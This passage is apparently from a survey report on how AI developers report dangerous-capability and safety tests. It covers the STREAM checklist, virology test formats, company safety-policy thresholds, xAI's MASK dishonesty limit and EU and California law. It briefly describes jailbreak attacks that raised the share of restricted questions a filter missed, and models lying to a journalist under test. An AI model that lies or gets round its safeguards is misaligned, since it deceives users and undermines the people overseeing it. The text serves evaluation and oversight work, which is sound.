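| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 11,500 | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 1,200 | 9,000 |

The first two rows are right apart from rounding, but the last two can't be right. The printed result for violence is larger than the number of violent requests. Swapping the two prevalences gives the printed results (0.194 × 59,300 ≈ 11,500 and 0.152 × 7,900 ≈ 1,200). Either the prevalences are in the wrong rows or somebody used the wrong ones to calculate the results, and the table doesn't show which. The paper's text repeats the printed figure for violence.

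The mistake doesn't affect the general argument, since the categories differ by a factor of hundreds either way while the refusal rates all look high. But it reverses the practical conclusion, because a developer should worry most about sexual content if the printed prevalences are correct, and about violence if the printed results are.

Even with correct inputs, the formula is accurate only if real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's and WildChat's users resemble the product's. It works worst for the dangers the three rankings emphasise. Suppose one request in a million seeks help with a chemical weapon and 1.4% of those succeed. The exposure is then 14 answers per billion requests, which is tiny compared with the figures for sexual content, but one of those answers could do more harm than all the others combined. Someone who wants a weapon will also keep trying, so the success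 rate for one attempt underestimates their chance of getting help.

Yu and colleagues include severity by estimating what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform in a year. They multiply 3.6 million requests by a 1% share of relevant requests, a 0.6% failure rate, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, and average damages of $31,591. This comes to about $13,600, which they report as roughly $10,000. Several of the inputs are guesses, and assuming much higher damages raises the result at least a hundredfold. But readers can see each guess and replace it, which they can't do with an unexplained severity scale from one to five.

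Exposure also depends on a product's popularity. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm in conversations about suicide attempts is about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, and the difference comes from the researchers' estimate that ChatGPT has 59% of this use and Claude 3%. The factor of 14 can help a regulator decide where to look first, but it doesn't help a parent choose between the two chatbots.

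## STREAM: a checklist for reporting dangerous-capability tests

Most public evidence about whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon comes from its developer's own model report. These reports often omit basic facts, such as how many questions a test had or how many the model refused to answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., August 2025) proposes a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, with 28 criteria for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological benchmarks. Before it was published, 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies commented on the standard. Its precedents include CONSORT, a checklist medical researchers use to report clinical trials.

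### The six groups of criteria

Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and further requirements for a full point.

| Group | Criteria | One criterion from the group | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Show one test question and a sample answer | Whether the question is typical of the test |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | State whether anyone checked the judge model against human experts or another judge | How closely they agreed |
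| Elicitation | 3 | List the safeguards that were active, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried |
| Model performance | 3 | Give a measure of uncertainty with the score | The number of times the test was run |
| Baseline performance | 5 | If human experts took the test, give their number and qualifications | How the testers recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | State what evidence would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

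No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, a multiple-choice test needs no judge, and if it also has no human comparison, only 19 criteria apply.

All the information has to be in the model report itself. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives expert scores but the model report leaves them out, the report loses the points. A reader who has to look through several papers can easily miss something, or find figures for a different version of the test.

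The elicitation criteria matter because refusals can make a capable model look ignorant. SecureBio, an outside evaluator that specialises in biological risks, gave several models a test on dangerous human pathogens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused almost nothing and scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered, though these may have been easier than the rest. If refusals count as wrong answers, Opus 4's score is below 10%, and a report that gave only this figure would be badly misleading.

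Readers also need to know which safeguards were on. In another SecureBio test, GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful biology prompts than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 had its safety filters on and GPT-5.5 had them off, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts in normal use.

McCaslin and colleagues use invented results to show what good reporting looks like. In one, a model scores 47.3% on a test, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. In another, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. If both come from the same test, a reader can work out that the experts' lead of about 15 points could be as small as 3 or as large as 26.

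Under the interpretation criteria, developers should also state how long their safety staff had to consider the results before release, whether there were notable disagreements about the results, and how the model's abilities might improve in the next three to six months. This forecast is useful because users often find better ways to prompt a model after its release.

### Full marks for a bad test

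STREAM grades how a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could test its model with ten easy questions, grade the answers with a judge model that often disagrees with experts, and still get full marks for a report that discloses all of this. McCaslin and colleagues accept this because readers would have the information they need to reject the test. They warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

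This limit makes the standard easier to apply, since experts can agree that a report should state the number of questions without agreeing on how many are enough. But if a company put a high STREAM score in a press release, readers could easily mistake it for a safety grade.

Selective reporting is a harder problem, because STREAM scores only the tests that appear in a report. Two criteria offer some protection. One requires developers to give results from other test conditions or state that they didn't try any, and another gives full credit only if they describe other important evidence behind their conclusion. Outsiders would still struggle to spot a dishonest answer. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that they would often be unable to tell when a developer had ignored a criterion that applies only in some circumstances.

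Complying with STREAM should take little work. Developers already have most of the information, many criteria can be met in only a few sentences, and the standard comes with a three-page template. Testing human experts is expensive, but a developer can instead explain why it didn't and offer another point of comparison.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available at the time. The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the results reflect ordinary reporting practice rather than compliance with the standard.

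For most of the tests, two analysts separately compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one analyst made this first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. All three researchers then discussed the judgements and settled the few disagreements that remained by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

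The procedure is careful, but all three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they say that other reasonable people might grade some items differently. Their account of the procedure doesn't include an agreement rate for the analysts, which STREAM requires for human-graded tests.

Of the 23 criteria in the overall tally, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven. This tally combines the best parts of all three reports, and each did much worse on its own. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

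Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. All three used a version of the same virology test, but Google reported confidence intervals without expert scores, and the other two did the reverse. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's results for six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three, which readers of Google's report could not have known. The virology comparison unfairly favors Gemini, though, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

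The seven unmet criteria include three that Reed and colleagues single out:

- **Sample questions.** Anthropic's report includes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but no example. Readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps.
- **Full details of elicitation.** The reports give some information about prompts and tools, but not enough for a reader to judge whether more effort would have produced a higher score.
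- **Conditions that would falsify the conclusion.** No report states concretely which combination of results would have led the developer to a different view of the model's abilities.

The third omission is the most serious, because without such conditions a developer can explain away almost any score. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate what they want with a hypothetical developer that lists five warning signs, such as a score above the expert average on at least two benchmarks, and tells two government institutes before testing that any three of the signs would raise the model's risk level.

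Companies may reply that the science is too young for fixed rules and that they need to weigh all the evidence together. Reed and colleagues accept this and suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results in advance, which they remain free to reinterpret. This would still be useful because a developer that changed its mind after seeing the scores would have to do so publicly. Whether those results should also require a company to act is a separate question.

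### How a question format can hide progress

A single detail, such as the answer format, can change how hard a test is. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, with an emphasis on troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, but SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer.

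| Format | o1 | o3 | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the one correct answer | 59% | 59% | OpenAI |
| Pick all the correct answers | 35% | 44% | SecureBio |

In the harder format, o3 scored nine points higher than its predecessor, but someone who read only OpenAI's report would conclude that it was no better at virology. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling, so that further improvement no longer raised them.

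OpenAI did name the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI did not warn readers how the format might affect the result. If it had not named the format, readers would have had no hint that the lack of progress might be an illusion.

The harder format produces larger score differences between models because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose each question lists five statements, and a model judges each one correctly 81% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right on 0.81⁵ of the questions, or 35%. A model that judges 85% of statements correctly gets 44%, so an improvement of four points per statement becomes a gain of nine points on the test. The harder format can make progress visible that would be hard to see in the easier one, but it can also make a small improvement look large.

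Chance may also explain part of the contrast. Assuming the two models answered the 322 questions independently, the 95% interval for o3's lead is 1.5 to 16.5 points in the harder format and −7.6 to 7.6 points in the easier one. These intervals overlap, though the correct intervals are probably narrower because both models answered the same questions. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. The easier format therefore probably hid a real improvement, but this is not certain.

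The risk of confusion has grown as more results have appeared. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in the harder format in April 2026, the model scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. Yet this looks like a decline next to the 59% in OpenAI's report on o3. The best protection against such mistakes is for one organisation to test every model in the same way. SecureBio now has a public dashboard with its scores for models from nine companies.

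### Keeping details from attackers

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A test question about modifying a virus, published with its correct answer, could help someone do it, and so could a list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Details of elicitation can also be commercially valuable, and any published question may end up in training data.

STREAM addresses the first problem by removing the dangerous parts. In an invented example, a question asks for a detailed protocol for enhancing a pathogen. STREAM blacks out the name of the pathogen and the trait to be enhanced, along with about 600 words of laboratory steps and 450 words of safety procedures in the answer. A reader can still see that the model had to write a long, technical plan, and a note places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. The note matters because a developer could otherwise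 choose an unusually easy or hard question to suit its argument.

In March 2025, before any of the three model reports came out, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* recommended publishing one redacted question per benchmark. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had already published redacted questions from a biological test in 2024. One question out of hundreds adds little risk of contamination, so the absence of examples in all three reports is hard to excuse on safety grounds.

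If a developer redacts every method it used to get past the safeguards, nothing useful remains. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers leave such details out of the report without losing points if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body.

How useful this is depends on what the third party confirms. Suppose a developer reports that its staff spent 240 hours trying to get past the model's safeguards, but withholds the methods. Readers learn most of what they wanted to know if an institute's experts confirm that the methods are as strong as those a capable attacker would use, but little if the institute confirms only that it received a list of methods. STREAM calls for the stronger kind of statement when sensitive details are needed to show that elicitation was rigorous, but for some details about safeguards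 it accepts a statement that the developer shared them with a third party.

The outside body also needs the freedom to publish unfavourable results. Under its published principles, SecureBio lets developers see its reports in advance and mark confidential business information for removal, but they may not remove results because they are unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Adding such a statement takes little effort and would improve any model report, because readers would know whether the missing parts matter.

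SecureBio keeps a hidden set of questions, as Bean and colleagues recommend, to protect its tests from leaks. It also gives developers only overall scores so they can't train for particular questions, but this prevents them from checking individual verdicts for mistakes.

### Model reports since STREAM

No 2026 model report is known to follow STREAM explicitly, and nobody seems to have published STREAM scores for one. McCaslin and colleagues planned to revise the standard as the science developed, but version 1 appears to be the latest. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, but there has been no second comparison to confirm this.

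Some 2026 reports contain much of what STREAM requires. SecureBio's account of GPT-5.5 gives the number of virology questions, the answer format, the number of runs (at least ten), the number of refusals (none) and the dates of access. It also explains that the human experts often answered only some of the questions. Two of SecureBio's staff helped write STREAM, which makes this level of detail unsurprising. But SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* names a different set of guidelines, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators to which SecureBio belongs. Under STREAM's single-document rule, a developer gets no credit for details in an evaluator's report unless its own model report repeats them.

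SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. A margin that small can only reflect variation between repeated runs of the same questions. Miller's method, which also accounts for the choice of questions, gives a standard error of up to 2.8 points. A developer could therefore report a measure of uncertainty, as STREAM requires, but omit the larger source of uncertainty.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, does well on some points that were weak in 2025. It gives a risk conclusion both with and without safeguards. Without them, Meta puts Muse Spark in its "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats. The report also explains that the biological results include no scores for Claude Opus 4.6 because it refused too many questions. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the virology test and GPT-5.4 scored 49.5%. The difference is less than one question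 out of 322, so the models are effectively tied.

Incomplete reporting also affects rival developers, as a footnote in Meta's report shows. According to OpenAI's report, GPT-5.4 had an average success rate of 11% on a test of hacking skills and solved 5 of 11 challenges at least once. Its score could therefore be given as 11% or 45%, but the second figure means little without the number of attempts, which Meta notes OpenAI did not disclose. STREAM requires reports to state the number of runs, but version 1 doesn't cover hacking tests.

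STREAM doesn't cover tests of safeguards either. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes that developers report their safeguards' results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, and how often the safeguards block harmless prompts. In SecureBio's tests, the released GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of safe prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts.

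### Evaluation Cards and the missing settings

Scoring a report against STREAM takes several people and many hours of reading. *Evaluation Cards*, a project from June 2026, uses software to check far more results in less depth. The software collects published scores from leaderboards, shared databases and other public sources, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and flags missing information without assigning grades. It covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, not only safety tests.

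The project counted 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of them lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on the length of the model's answer was missing most often, in 95.6% of cases. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, was missing in 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run were always missing.

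The length limit matters because a model that reaches it may stop before giving its final answer. The limit was partly why the American, British and Singaporean testers got different maths scores from the same model.

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and somebody else had published a result. The outsiders' results included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none. An average of exactly zero is suspicious because the software relies heavily on structured data and may miss settings that a developer describes in the text of a model report. The figures are good evidence that readers can't find these settings in the usual public databases, but weaker evidence that developers never disclose them.

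Evaluation Cards and STREAM would help reveal different problems in the virology example. Evaluation Cards stores each score with its benchmark, subset and scoring rule, so readers could distinguish o3's 59% from its 44% as long as the sources named the formats. It would not show that scores on the easier format might have reached their ceiling. STREAM is better suited to revealing this problem because it requires developers to flag scoring details that could affect how readers interpret a result.

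Such a large collection inevitably contains errors, and the EvalEval Coalition, which runs the project, invites readers to report them and keeps a record of corrections. A more basic limit is that readers usually have nothing to compare a score with, because only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. Others probably come from different settings, but readers can seldom tell which, because so few results include the settings used.

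## The thresholds in companies' safety policies

In a safety policy, an AI developer describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. METR, an outside evaluator, proposed such policies in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also from METR, lists twelve companies that have one. The law now requires some developers to publish theirs. The thresholds in a policy are supposed to determine how the company acts on test results, so outsiders can check whether it followed the policy only if they can tell which results would cross a threshold.

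### Four policies on one danger

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all have rules about models that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The latest versions appear to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 from July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 from April 2026; and the framework that xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June. The table's wording for Google DeepMind comes from the company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which applies the framework to one model. Its approval rule comes from a secondary analysis, ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

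| Company | Threshold | Tests | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use potentially catastrophic weapons | Not fixed in advance | Anthropic, which aims to have outsiders review its risk reports | Protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Chosen for each model, with no fixed pass mark | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | No release until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk |
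| Google DeepMind | "meaningful uplift leading to additional expected harm at a severe scale" | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment | A corporate governance body | No general release until that body approves a written argument that the risk is acceptable |
| xAI | "Risk tiers", which the framework doesn't define | Public and internal benchmarks of xAI's choice | Not named | No release unless xAI judges the risk acceptable; it may restrict features or users |

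"Uplift" is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. None of the four companies gives a score at which uplift becomes "significant" or "meaningful". Suppose researchers ask 20 biology graduates to plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous experiment, and the half who use the model get 50% more steps right than the rest. Whether that is significant depends on which steps they were, what the other half could look up, and what a real attacker would still lack. Such studies also differ in who counts as a novice and how the plans are marked, so companies have no agreed pass mark to adopt. Google DeepMind calls its own estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

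### Why Claude Opus 4 got stronger protections

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any earlier Claude model, including filters for weapons-related conversations and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic added them because it could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice make a weapon, as it had for earlier models. It had not established that Opus 4 could do this.

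This was a sensible way to handle the doubt, since a needless filter inconveniences some biologists, while a missing one could contribute to a catastrophe. But outsiders could not check the decision. Reed and colleagues found that the Opus 4 report did not state which results would have changed Anthropic's view. A less careful company could have applied the same wording to the same scores and concluded that the help was not "significant".

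A test result can rule a danger out or rule it in, and these require different kinds of test. The effect of a result on the odds that a model is dangerous is

odds after = odds before × P(result | dangerous) / P(result | not dangerous)

A result rules out the danger if a dangerous model would almost never produce it, which makes the fraction close to zero. One example is failing an easy exam on handling viruses, provided that the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance and the model didn't refuse to answer. Ruling the danger in takes a result that a harmless model would almost never produce, which makes the fraction large. This requires a much more realistic test, such as a long trial in which novices do laboratory work with the model's help.

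A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top. Suppose 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones would score above 85% on the virus exam. A score above 85% multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so testers learn almost nothing from it. A score below 85% would cut those odds to a tenth of what they were, but hardly any new model scores that low.

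WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, seems to have reached this point. Grok 4 scored 87% on the test's biology questions in August 2025. A year later Grok 4.6 scored 90.0%, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (xAI's recent model reports use the name SpaceXAI). The human baseline in the company's earlier reports is 61%. Such a high score can't rule out the danger, but it doesn't confirm it either, because picking the right answer from a list is very different from growing a pathogen.

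Once models score near the top of the easy tests, companies can no longer use those tests to rule out dangers, but they don't yet have good tests to confirm them. OpenAI reached this position on hacking in 2026, when it concluded after tests and expert assessments of a new model that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". The change matters because OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model, even if the company never plans to release it.

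### xAI's limit on lying

A numerical threshold avoids the trouble with words like "significant". On 20 August, xAI (2025) published two. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and only while "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public honesty test with 1,000 questions. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the scoring, which works like this:

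1. The model answers in a situation where lying would pay. For example, it might handle publicity for a firm that has leaked customer data, and a journalist asks whether there was a leak.
2. In a separate scenario, the testers find out what the model believes.
3. If the model's beliefs are consistent and it told the journalist the opposite, the answer counts as a lie.

A model with inconsistent beliefs can't lie by this definition, so a confused model may get a better score than a well-informed one.

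The scores below come from the company's own model reports, except those for Grok 4 Fast, which come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*.

| Model | Date of report | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | MASK | 47% (63% without reasoning) |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | MASK | 49% (46% without reasoning) |
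| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | Summer 2026 | MASK with new grading | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | Summer 2026 | MASK with new grading | 1.90% |

xAI gave no reason for setting the limit at one half. AILuminate's grade boundaries at least refer to what other systems achieve, but nothing in xAI's policy explains why 499 lies in 1,000 questions would be acceptable and 500 would not. The limit was also supposed to address the risk of losing control of an AI system. A critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with that risk. This seems largely right, since a model that lies to a journalist on an employer's behalf isn't necessarily one that would deceive its developers to escape their control.

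Still, the limit was clear enough for outsiders to see when xAI exceeded it. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the policy, reported a rate of 71.9% without mentioning the limit. xAI wrote that the result posed no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. The policy has no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledged in the same model card that the model can serve as a general chatbot. Grok 4 Fast also exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning, an option that xAI advertises in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) for applications that need quick replies.

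Even the apparent passes are uncertain. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports 49% for the reasoning version. With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 52%, which includes the limit.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) then switched to "a modified version" of MASK without describing the modification. It compares the new model's 27% with 43% for Grok 4, which is exactly Grok 4's original score. This suggests that Grok 4 was never run on the modified test. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* then introduced new grading that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is reasonable, because playing a role isn't lying. But neither report with the new grading gives its model's score under the old grading, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% comes from more honest answers.

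A limit of 50% would be useless under the new grading. The reported rate nearly tripled between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, and it would still have to rise 26-fold to reach that limit. However, the company had stopped using the test as a limit by the time of the Grok 4.5 report, which calls the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

### What a perfect score can prove

The other limit, 1 answer in 20 restricted questions, looks easy to check, because a model that refuses every question in a test must surely meet it. Whether it does depends on the number of questions. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

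(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when a test finds no failures. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million requests, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

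Grok 4.6 refused 100.0% of the dangerous questions in SpaceXAI's biology and chemistry tests, but the report doesn't give the number of questions. The upper bound on the share of such questions the model would answer is 1% if there were 300 questions and about 10% if there were 30. A perfect score on 30 questions wouldn't establish that the model meets the old limit of 1 in 20, because that takes about 60 questions.

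The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the requests that matter, but test prompts are not. A test's authors write or select the prompts, often as variants of a few ideas. Attackers look for prompts the authors didn't think of, and they repeat the ones that work. So the 1% applies at best to further prompts that the same people would write in the same way.

The Grok 4.1 report shows how much this can matter. It tested the filter for restricted questions, first with plain questions and then with added instructions to bypass it.

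| Questions | Missed when asked plainly | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology | 3% | 20% |
| Restricted chemistry | 0% | 12% |

Nobody could have calculated the 12% from the 0% for chemistry. The model itself may refuse some questions that the filter misses, so these figures aren't quite the answer rate in xAI's limit. But xAI never specified whether the limit applied to plain questions or to attacks, and on the biology figures, whether the model passed could depend on that choice.

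xAI's reports contain another warning about test prompts. While preparing the Grok 4.1 report, the company found that its earlier refusal results covered only the English prompts, although the reports had described tests in six languages. The limit of 1 in 20 belonged to a different test, but the same mistake there could have turned a fail into a pass without anyone outside noticing.

### How the policies changed in 2025 and 2026

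All four companies revised their policies between April 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic's revision was the most consequential. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, describes itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place in time.

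Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors don't, though it has promised to follow them in some cases where it can be confident that its competitors are doing so. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

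In return, the new policy requires Anthropic to publish more. Anthropic must explain in regular risk reports why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and will grade its own progress, though it stresses that the goals are "not hard commitments". Outsiders therefore have more information to criticise but fewer promises to hold the company to. The practical change is smaller for the weapons threshold in the table than for the policy as a whole, because Anthropic still promises to maintain protections at least as strong as those on Opus 4. By July, Anthropic had published four more versions of the policy, including one in May that revised a weapons threshold.

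OpenAI had already revised its safety framework in April 2025 to let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI describes the same revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as setting stronger requirements for reducing risks.

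In September, Google DeepMind (2025) defined its critical capability levels (the thresholds for its strictest measures) more precisely and described how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026, it added a second kind of threshold, "tracked capability levels", in some domains.

xAI went in the opposite direction. In December 2025, xAI kept both numerical limits and adopted a Californian law's definition of catastrophe, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured instead of 100 deaths. The framework of June 2026 contains neither limit and doesn't mention MASK. The decision to release a model now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

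### Judgement against fixed numbers

The companies have a reasonable case for relying on judgement rather than fixed scores. Anthropic argues that AI is developing too fast for it to specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A fixed score on WMDP would have stopped being useful as models approached the top of the scale. Developers can also train for a known pass mark. If the test is flawed, a strict limit can be counterproductive. For instance, if MASK counted role-play as lying, a limit of 5% might have kept xAI from releasing models that were good at playing characters. Judgement also allows a company to act on weak evidence of danger, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

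Critics object that outsiders can't check a threshold that depends only on the company's judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that policy, finds that the policy has improved but still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complains that, for safeguards against misuse, it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Anthropic concedes part of the point, writing that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's and that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate.

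A number in a threshold doesn't help if outsiders can't observe the quantity it refers to. One of Anthropic's thresholds for AI that automates AI research is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI. That is far more specific than "significantly help", but outsiders lack most of the data needed to apply it to Anthropic's research.

xAI's experience gives the critics their best evidence. The limit on MASK was arbitrary and poorly matched to the risk, but because xAI had published it, anybody who read the figure of 71.9% could see that the company had exceeded it. The Grok 4.6 report offers no such opportunity. It places the model "below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge", where FAIF is the June framework, which gives no score for any test. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on SecureBio's virology test, while the Grok 4 report puts human experts at 22.1%. The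 two figures may come from different formats of the test, but even a reader who knew the format couldn't work out what score would have been too high.

A company could keep its judgement and still let outsiders check more of it. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing an indicative set of results in advance, which would suit a safety policy well. For the weapons threshold, the company would state which tests and versions it would use, how many questions they contain, whether attacks count, and which scores would normally trigger stronger protections. It could depart from those scores if it explained why. When it changed a test, it would score at least one model under both the old and the new grading.

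This would not stop a company from explaining away an inconvenient score. Someone outside the company would still have to judge the explanation, as METR did for one part of an Anthropic risk report.

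## What laws and official guidance require of safety tests

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both impose duties on developers of the most advanced models, so these developers no longer have full discretion over how to handle a worrying test result. Suppose a large AI company tests a new model on 300 in-house questions about handling dangerous viruses, and a judge model marks 210 of the answers (70%) correct. The company's previous model scored 66%. The next paragraphs explain what the company must do with this result if both laws apply to it.

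| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test | Some evaluation is compulsory, but the company chooses which | Only if the company's own published framework calls for it |
| Document it | All relevant results, the scoring method and at least five random samples | A summary of the assessment and its results |
| Show it to a regulator | Full report by the release date | Summary only, and only for risks from the company's internal use |
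| Publish it | High-level summary, in some cases | Summary, with redactions |
| Have outsiders check it | Yes, with exceptions | No, but the company must state how far outsiders were involved |
| Who enforces | European Commission | California's Attorney General |

A result on the burglary benchmark would probably fall outside both laws. SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's code requires developers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. They must also look for other risks of similar scale.

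### Article 55 and the Digital Omnibus

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models, whose effects could spread across the EU. It requires their developers to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (activemind.legal, *Article 55*). Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't specify a protocol, a test or a score.

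This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Enforcement began a year later. The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A compliance guide from risktemplate-site.pages.dev (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

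The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, seems not to have changed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes delays to the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text that marks every change the Omnibus made, shows none in that article. Article 53 requires developers to keep records of their testing and its results, and to give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. No change to Article 55 was found either.

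### What the EU's code adds

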